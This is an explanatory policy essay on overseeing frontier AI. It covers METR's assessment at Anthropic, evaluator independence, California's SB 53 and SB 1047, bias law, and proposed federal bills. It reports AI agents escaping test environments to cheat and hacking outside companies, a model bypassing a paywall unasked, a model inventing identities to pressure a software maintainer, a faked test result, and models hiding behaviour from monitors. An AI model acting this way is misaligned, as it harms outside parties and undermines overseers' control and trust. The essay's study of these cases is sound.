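METR's largest published exercise of this kind, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether the company's models were honest. That matters for alignment because faster research leaves less time to find a fault in one model before that model helps to build the next.

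METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. On the scale in the table, METR had extensive access to records and staff for this assessment, but little access to the models themselves.

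METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

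Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

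Halfway through the project, Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Without knowing that split, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept any promise to spend more on safety.

The access was still useful because it let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

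The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

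An evaluator limited to asking Claude questions could not have made these criticisms. However, METR could only publish its disagreement, not require Anthropic to correct a report or change its plans.

### The independence of evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it used the company's models for free. Most of METR's income comes from donations, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it does not appear to need the companies' money.

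Besides money, job prospects and social ties can influence assessors. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that such ties are too close. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

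METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

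Independence matters less for a bias audit than for METR's work, which nobody can repeat without Anthropic's permission. Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. A biased auditor could still favour the client, but a second auditor with the same data could expose the error by repeating the calculation.

Qualified people with no connection to the industry are also hard to find. Among the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate how few people have the necessary expertise and how often the companies hire them, though they do not discredit the research.

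### The deadline for hiring auditors

Demand for evaluators is about to rise. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The White House task force on AI, known as the Super Intelligence Force, has now given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

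An official can check whether a company has met the deadline for hiring an auditor by asking to see the contract, but the contract's terms matter more. A company could hire a well-known firm and only let it query the finished model, or it could let the auditors read training records and interview engineers. Either arrangement would satisfy a rule that only requires hiring an auditor. Companies and officials also have to settle who may redact the findings and what happens if an auditor finds a serious fault.

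Anthropic currently gives outside evaluators relatively generous access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company has given six METR staff workspace, equipment and use of its internal tools, while keeping the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If every frontier developer wanted a team like METR's by the end of December, there might not be enough experienced people. Companies that started late could meet the deadline with auditors who were experienced with paperwork but knew little about how models deceive evaluators.

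### Incident reports in California

SB 53 gives California a source of information that does not depend on developers inviting evaluators in. Since January 2026, frontier developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports.

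The public does not yet have an official count of these reports. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its annual summaries until 2027. Those summaries will combine the reports and remove identifying details. A low number in the first summary could mean that little had gone wrong, that companies had missed or concealed incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the law's definition.

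Two cases from 2026 suggest that the definition will exclude much. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, bypassed a paywall without being asked to, in order to get vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic said Claude had not accessed individual voters' records. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

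In both cases, a model affected people outside the company in a way its developer did not intend. Neither seems to qualify as a critical safety incident on the published facts, because nobody was injured and SB 53's deception clause covers only deception of the developer. The second case also arose in a safety evaluation, which the clause may exclude. The public learned about both anyway, because Anthropic confirmed or disclosed them.

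Even when an incident qualifies, the developer can't report it without noticing it, so it goes unreported if the model hides its behaviour from the company's monitors. A company that does notice might still be tempted to keep quiet. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so if officials would learn of one in ten concealed incidents, the expected penalty is at most $100,000 per violation. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the damage to its reputation from being caught is probably a stronger deterrent. *Trust but Verify* lists getting enough information on serious incidents to the government as one of the things California still has to achieve.

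### Staff as a source of evidence

Employees can reveal what a company's records leave out, such as a test that a manager cancelled or a result that nobody followed up on. METR's interviews at Anthropic depended on this kind of knowledge. A recent dispute at OpenAI raises the question of how freely staff can share it.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

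The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator an accurate picture, and a company could enforce the rule for ordinary reasons and still frighten other staff. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But other employees may become more cautious even without knowing who was right. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may give an evaluator only the answers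 a manager has approved.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who gave the same information to a private evaluator such as METR might have no protection under SB 53, because such evaluators are not among the listed recipients, even though companies increasingly present them as their main outside check.

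Workers can report suspected bias more easily than AI safety researchers can report alignment risks. Title VII prohibits retaliation against an employee who files a discrimination charge, and the EEOC can demand the hiring records itself. The employee only has to tell officials about the problem, whereas a safety researcher may have to explain unpublished technical evidence that the company regards as a trade secret.

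### The developers' case for confidentiality

Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is about safety as well as trade secrets. If METR had published a detailed account of what was making Anthropic's research faster, competitors could have copied the methods, and the report might have increased the risk it was meant to measure.

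Sharing secrets with evaluators also has risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. But a small non-profit that holds secrets from several leading companies may struggle to defend itself against a government.

Bias law largely avoids the conflict between proving compliance and protecting confidential information. An employer can publish selection rates without revealing how its software works or who applied. For alignment, the most persuasive evidence is often information a rival would want, such as how the developer trained the model or where its research is stuck.

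A company may have good reason to keep some information secret, but that does not justify letting it make every decision about what to withhold. Anthropic decided what to redact, and some of the evidence that could help a competitor may also embarrass Anthropic. METR's table of redactions reduces this problem because it would reveal a suspicious pattern, such as the removal of everything unfavourable, but it cannot show whether a particular redaction was necessary.

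Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could give evaluators deep access without handing over the weights, for example through secure remote connections or supervised work on the company's premises, backed by legal duties of confidentiality. These measures protect well against theft, but readers still see only the conclusions. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the full evidence. Legislators could then examine it without releasing it to Anthropic's competitors, though they would need technical staff to interpret it and would have to keep it secure.

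The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for some facts than for others. A description of a new training method could save a rival months of work. Disclosing the approximate share of computing power a company devotes to safety would help a rival very little, yet Anthropic withdrew that check.

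## Getting a rule passed and keeping it in force

Officials can enforce a rule only if legislators pass it and later governments leave it in place. Bias rules have usually been easier to pass than rules on alignment risks because more people can see whom the rules help, but they have not always been easier to keep.

### Victims, agencies and advocates

A woman rejected by a hiring tool can testify to a legislative committee, and the employer's files may show that the same thing happened to hundreds of others. Established organisations will take up her case. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil-rights coalition, for example, criticises the president's 2025 order against disparate impact in *Trump's Executive Order*. Legislators who want a new rule on hiring software can also assign it to an agency that already handles discrimination complaints.

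Supporters of alignment rules have had fewer existing institutions and less evidence to draw on. California legislators proposed a new oversight body, the Board of Frontier Models, in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI models. The bill had organised advocates, with sponsors including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, but they were asking for protection against disasters that had not happened. Legislators who vote for a bias rule may later be able to show that selection rates improved, but they could not show that a safety rule had prevented a catastrophe.

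Bias and alignment rules also face different opponents. A frontier-model law burdens only a handful of companies, though they are rich and legislators depend on them for technical knowledge. A law on automated decisions burdens every employer, bank and landlord that buys the software. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the interests of more than three million businesses, presses Colorado for more time to comply with such a law. Bias rules therefore have more organised supporters than alignment rules, but also more businesses with a reason to resist them.

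### The case for putting present harms first

An essay in The Conversation, written shortly before the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023, argues that legislators should start with harms that already exist, such as bias and the exploitation of workers. It gives three reasons for doubting alignment as a guide to policy. The goals of alignment research are vague, and a system could meet a goal such as "preventing human extinction" and still do immense harm. Many of AI's harms have social and economic causes that changing a model would not remove. Finally, treating safety as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, although democratic institutions should make that decision.

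Limited budgets strengthen this case. An inspector who checks hiring tools can find unlawful discrimination this year and get compensation for the people it affected. The same inspector, assigned to loss-of-control risks, might spend the year reading company plans without learning whether anyone was safer. People harmed by biased systems also tend to have less influence over governments than AI companies do.

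Since 2023, AI agents have broken out of test environments, so some alignment risks are no longer speculative, though human extinction still is. The objection about who decides is as strong as before. Under SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025, developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which is close to the arrangement the essay opposed.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", advice that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. For instance, critics say that warnings about extinction increased hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's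 success caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation instead.

### Experiments on the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI as a threat to humanity affect what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about this threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The first experiment measured what participants thought AI was capable of causing. The second measured how likely they thought the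 outcomes were and how much they thought the outcomes would matter, and the third measured all three.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points.

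One result did fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third study, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. That study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate every kind of outcome, but it gives good reason to doubt the earlier result.

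These experiments are better evidence about readers than about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee with limited time may have to neglect hiring tools to work on catastrophic risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

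California's experience in 2024 is slight evidence against distraction at that level. In the 30 days before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks. The legislature evidently found time for both those bills and SB 1047, though one state's record for one year cannot settle the question.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Their most pressing concerns were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A politician who followed public opinion in early 2024 would therefore have had a simpler reason to prefer bias rules.

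### The evidence dilemma

Governments usually learn how to regulate a product from its accidents, which works badly if the first serious accident could be enormous or irreversible. After Newsom's veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a statement published by the California State Senate that catastrophic threats might "materialize quickly" and called the veto a gamble with public safety. Deceptive behaviour makes this worse because a model that hides its faults delays the evidence that would persuade a legislature to act.

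Suppose a safeguard would cost developers $200 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. It is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.4%, because half of 0.4% of $100 billion is $200 million. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.01% would expect a benefit of $5 million a year, and an advocate who puts it at 2% would expect $1 billion. There is no record of such accidents to check either estimate against, and nobody has measured whether the safeguard would halve the risk. A legislator considering a rule for the hiring tool, by contrast, can look up how many women it has already turned away.

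Ziosi and colleagues call this choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". They propose writing the first rules so that they produce evidence for later ones, and SB 53 follows this approach. A sceptic and an advocate can both support such a law because each expects the evidence to favour their side. Such a law also costs far less than the safeguard in the example.

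Gathering evidence before passing stricter rules works only if the evidence is good. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most failures in which nobody is hurt, and developers choose much of what they disclose about their safeguards. A company that opposed stricter rules could also keep asking for another year of data. Legislators could reduce that risk by stating in advance what evidence would lead them to pass stricter rules, such as a certain number of escapes from test environments in a year.

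### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, set duties for developers without waiting for more evidence. The enrolled text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, along with some models made by fine-tuning them. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a detailed safety protocol and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every modified copy that the developer controlled. The developer had to specify in the protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, and had to consider whether a sudden one would disrupt critical infrastructure.

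The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. No Californian law has included such a prohibition since. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included acts by a poorly supervised model that met the same thresholds and would be serious crimes if a person committed them. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

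A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a repeat. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

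The bill would have been easier than SB 53 to apply to the agent that faked its test result. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Attorney General would not have had to prove that the model used deception or that the deception targeted its developer. But connecting a faked software test to mass casualties would have been just as hard.

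Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The final shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, which partly answers the first objection. But a company that published its weights would still have had to judge the risk from versions other people might make. The second objection was stronger, because there was no accepted test a developer could use to show that a risk of deception or loss of control was reasonable. OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

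### The veto and the case for regulating uses

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions but ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security".

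The main argument for regulating uses instead of models is that the risk depends on what a model is used for. A small model that controls a chemical plant could be more dangerous than a large one that summarises meeting notes. A rule on uses also lets officials apply what they already know about chemical plants or hiring, and measure harm where it occurs. Bias law has always worked this way, since Title VII applies to an employer's decision and not to the software behind it.

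Rules on how AI is used may not cover a model that has not been deployed. A model that escapes during a test has no customer and no high-risk setting, and it may have been built only to write software. Such rules can also require the same tendency in a model to be dealt with separately in every industry, although only the developer can retrain the model.

Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act. He wanted any such law to be based on empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. CSIS describes the bill's shutdown duty as one of its most controversial provisions, but Newsom did not single it out for criticism.

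Newsom's point about small models was an argument for a broader law. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its most extensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS thinks this provision might have met Newsom's concern, but legislators dropped it.

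### What survived in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI. The report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party testing. SB 53 followed in September and replaced SB 1047's prohibition with duties to plan and disclose.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way within a single bill. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53. The table, based on CSIS's comparison and the text of SB 1047, shows what changed.

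| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, earlier versions | RAISE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional | Required at first | Optional |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes at first | No |
| Main financial threshold | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue |
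| Deaths that count as a catastrophe | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Loss of control named as a risk | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Early drafts of RAISE also covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on a larger model's answers. CSIS suggests that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 prompted this clause and that legislators removed it because another technique might produce small, powerful models just as well.

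The last row of the table is an exception to the general weakening. SB 53 has much lighter duties than SB 1047, with weaker penalties and prohibitions, but it was the first of these measures to list loss of control as a catastrophic risk, and it added a clause on deception. A company may find it easier to accept a frank description of a risk when the law only requires it to write a plan.

CSIS concludes that the strictest American bills have failed while modest ones that resemble industry practice have become law. It reports fierce opposition to RAISE's audit requirement, which suggests that lobbying explains part of this pattern. But legislators may instead have dropped the requirement because they were persuaded that nobody yet knew how to audit a frontier model. Illinois is an exception to the trend, since it approved a frontier-model law in 2026 that requires outside evaluation.

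### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Clear definitions and simple measurements are not enough to protect a rule. Disparate impact has both, yet President Trump's order of April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate this form of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies had to give such cases low priority, review pending investigations within 45 days and review existing court settlements within 90. The Attorney General had to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

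The order's main argument is that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will balance their hiring by race and abandon useful tests. This could happen, although employers who can defend a test as job-related do not have to equalise their results.

The administration has since carried out much of the order. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The EEOC's plan to withdraw its hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

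The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's rules would also shift more of the burden of proof to rejected applicants. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. An employer would need to show only that a practice was rational or helpful. A rejected applicant would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would work equally well. If courts agreed, the employer in the hiring example would barely have to justify the program's rankings.

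Title VII remains in force, however, and rejected applicants can still sue when the EEOC will not. Bias law therefore depends less on officials' willingness to enforce it than SB 53 does, since only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April xAI sued, making six constitutional claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued, among other things, that the law forced developers to promote the state's views on racial justice.

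The Justice Department (2026) joined the case later that month. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Legislators then replaced the law before it applied. They introduced the new bill on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new law's duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a system that helps to make important decisions about them. Companies must also give anyone who gets a bad result a plain explanation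 of the system's role within 30 days, and that person can correct false personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

The original law might have required the maker of the hiring tool to explain why the tool shortlisted men at twice the rate of women. Under the new one, each rejected woman can find out that a program took part in the decision and ask for a review, but she might never learn about the pattern. The new act leaves that pattern to existing discrimination law, although it does settle how courts should divide the blame between the developer and the employer.

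PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. That is fair for individual decisions, since a right to human review is worth having. But Colorado has dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, while the duties to disclose have survived with almost unanimous support. Discussions of AI law often group bias rules with transparency rules, but in Colorado only the transparency rules proved easy to keep.

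Even the narrower law is not yet secure. By late October the Attorney General's office had published interim draft rules that kept the January start date, and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect.

### The European postponement

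The European Union has delayed its bias rules without repealing them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the requirement to examine training data for bias, were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them until 2 December 2027.

The EU kept to its schedule for enforcing its duties on the most capable general-purpose models, so on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers that had failed to assess systemic risks. A company selling a biased hiring program had another 16 months before the Act's detailed requirements applied to it. European equal-treatment law still covered the program, as Title VII does in the United States, but among the rules written specifically for AI, those covering alignment risks became enforceable first.

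### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 several companies reported that their agents had acted outside the environments meant to contain them. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet in an attempt to cheat on a test. They then entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a monitor to block escape attempts, and OpenAI promised more isolated test environments.

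These incidents had identifiable victims outside the laboratory, which the political case for alignment rules had lacked. They also weakened the case for regulating only uses, because the agents were being tested and no customer had deployed them. SB 53 would probably not have required developers to report most of the incidents, since its definition of a reportable incident generally depends on injury or on deception of the developer. SB 1047's list of reportable incidents included the critical failure of a developer's technical controls. The state would still have had to show an increased risk of catastrophe, but that is easier to argue about an agent that has broken into another company than about one that has faked a test.

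Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, responded in September by asking for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also gained new attention. It would require AI companies to build in a human-activated "kill switch", an idea that state legislators had left out of their bills after SB 1047.

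The new bipartisan efforts had causes besides the incidents. Solender dates them to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risk, almost two months after the first reports of escaped agents. The companies' position had also changed. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers.

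Support in Congress was still not enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. By the end of the year, however, the White House's task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, a requirement that California and New York had dropped from their laws.

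## Proposals to close the gap

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

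Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a more demanding plan. A British parliamentary committee has recommended new legislation. The table compares these proposals with two general methods meant to avoid the problem of measuring deception. A safety case requires the developer to argue that its model is safe, and strict liability requires the developer to pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless.

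| Proposal | Harm | Test or standard | When it applies | Possible orders | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Development, internal use, release | Suspension if catastrophe is imminent | Private verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Danger from advanced models | Government approval | Before release | Refusal of release | Private verifiers |
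| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger; unintended acts against outsiders | Government safety standards | Before internal use and release | Blocked release; limits on capability growth | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent disaster above similar thresholds | Proof that satisfies a federal court | Release or use | Court order blocking the model | Private evaluators |
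| Amodei's plan | Risks from frontier models | Risk assessments and outside tests | Training onwards | Blocked training; a wait between models | Evaluators inside companies |
| UK committee | Harms that government would define | Safety evidence; duty to prevent harm | Training onwards | Restricted or halted deployment | Independent verifiers |
| Safety case | Whatever the law names | A convincing argument | Before each stage the law names | Refusal to let the developer proceed | A regulator |
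| Strict liability | Actual harm to a victim | Proof that the model caused it | After the harm | Compensation | Courts |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

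The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July text, which took most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 but treated incidents more broadly. Loss of control became reportable even if no one was injured. The bill also restored a clause on models that deceive their developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum had found missing from the June draft. The clause kept SB 53's hardest condition to meet, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

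Under the July text, a company's duties would grow with its size. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Only a "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety claims. Counting spending improves on SB 53's revenue threshold, but a laboratory with no sales would still avoid the heavier duties.

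The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If a model is expected to bring $10 billion of benefits and the disaster would cost $500 billion, the safeguards are adequate when the chance of disaster is below 2%. The verifier could not determine from a thousand clean tests whether that chance is 1% or 3%, because nobody knows how often a deceptive act would lead to a disaster.

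A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying it. No American official clearly has this power over internal use today, but it would apply only when a catastrophe was imminent. If a company reported a dozen deceptive incidents and none indicated a large enough disaster, the Secretary could do nothing about the model. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials could not act on a breach of those either.

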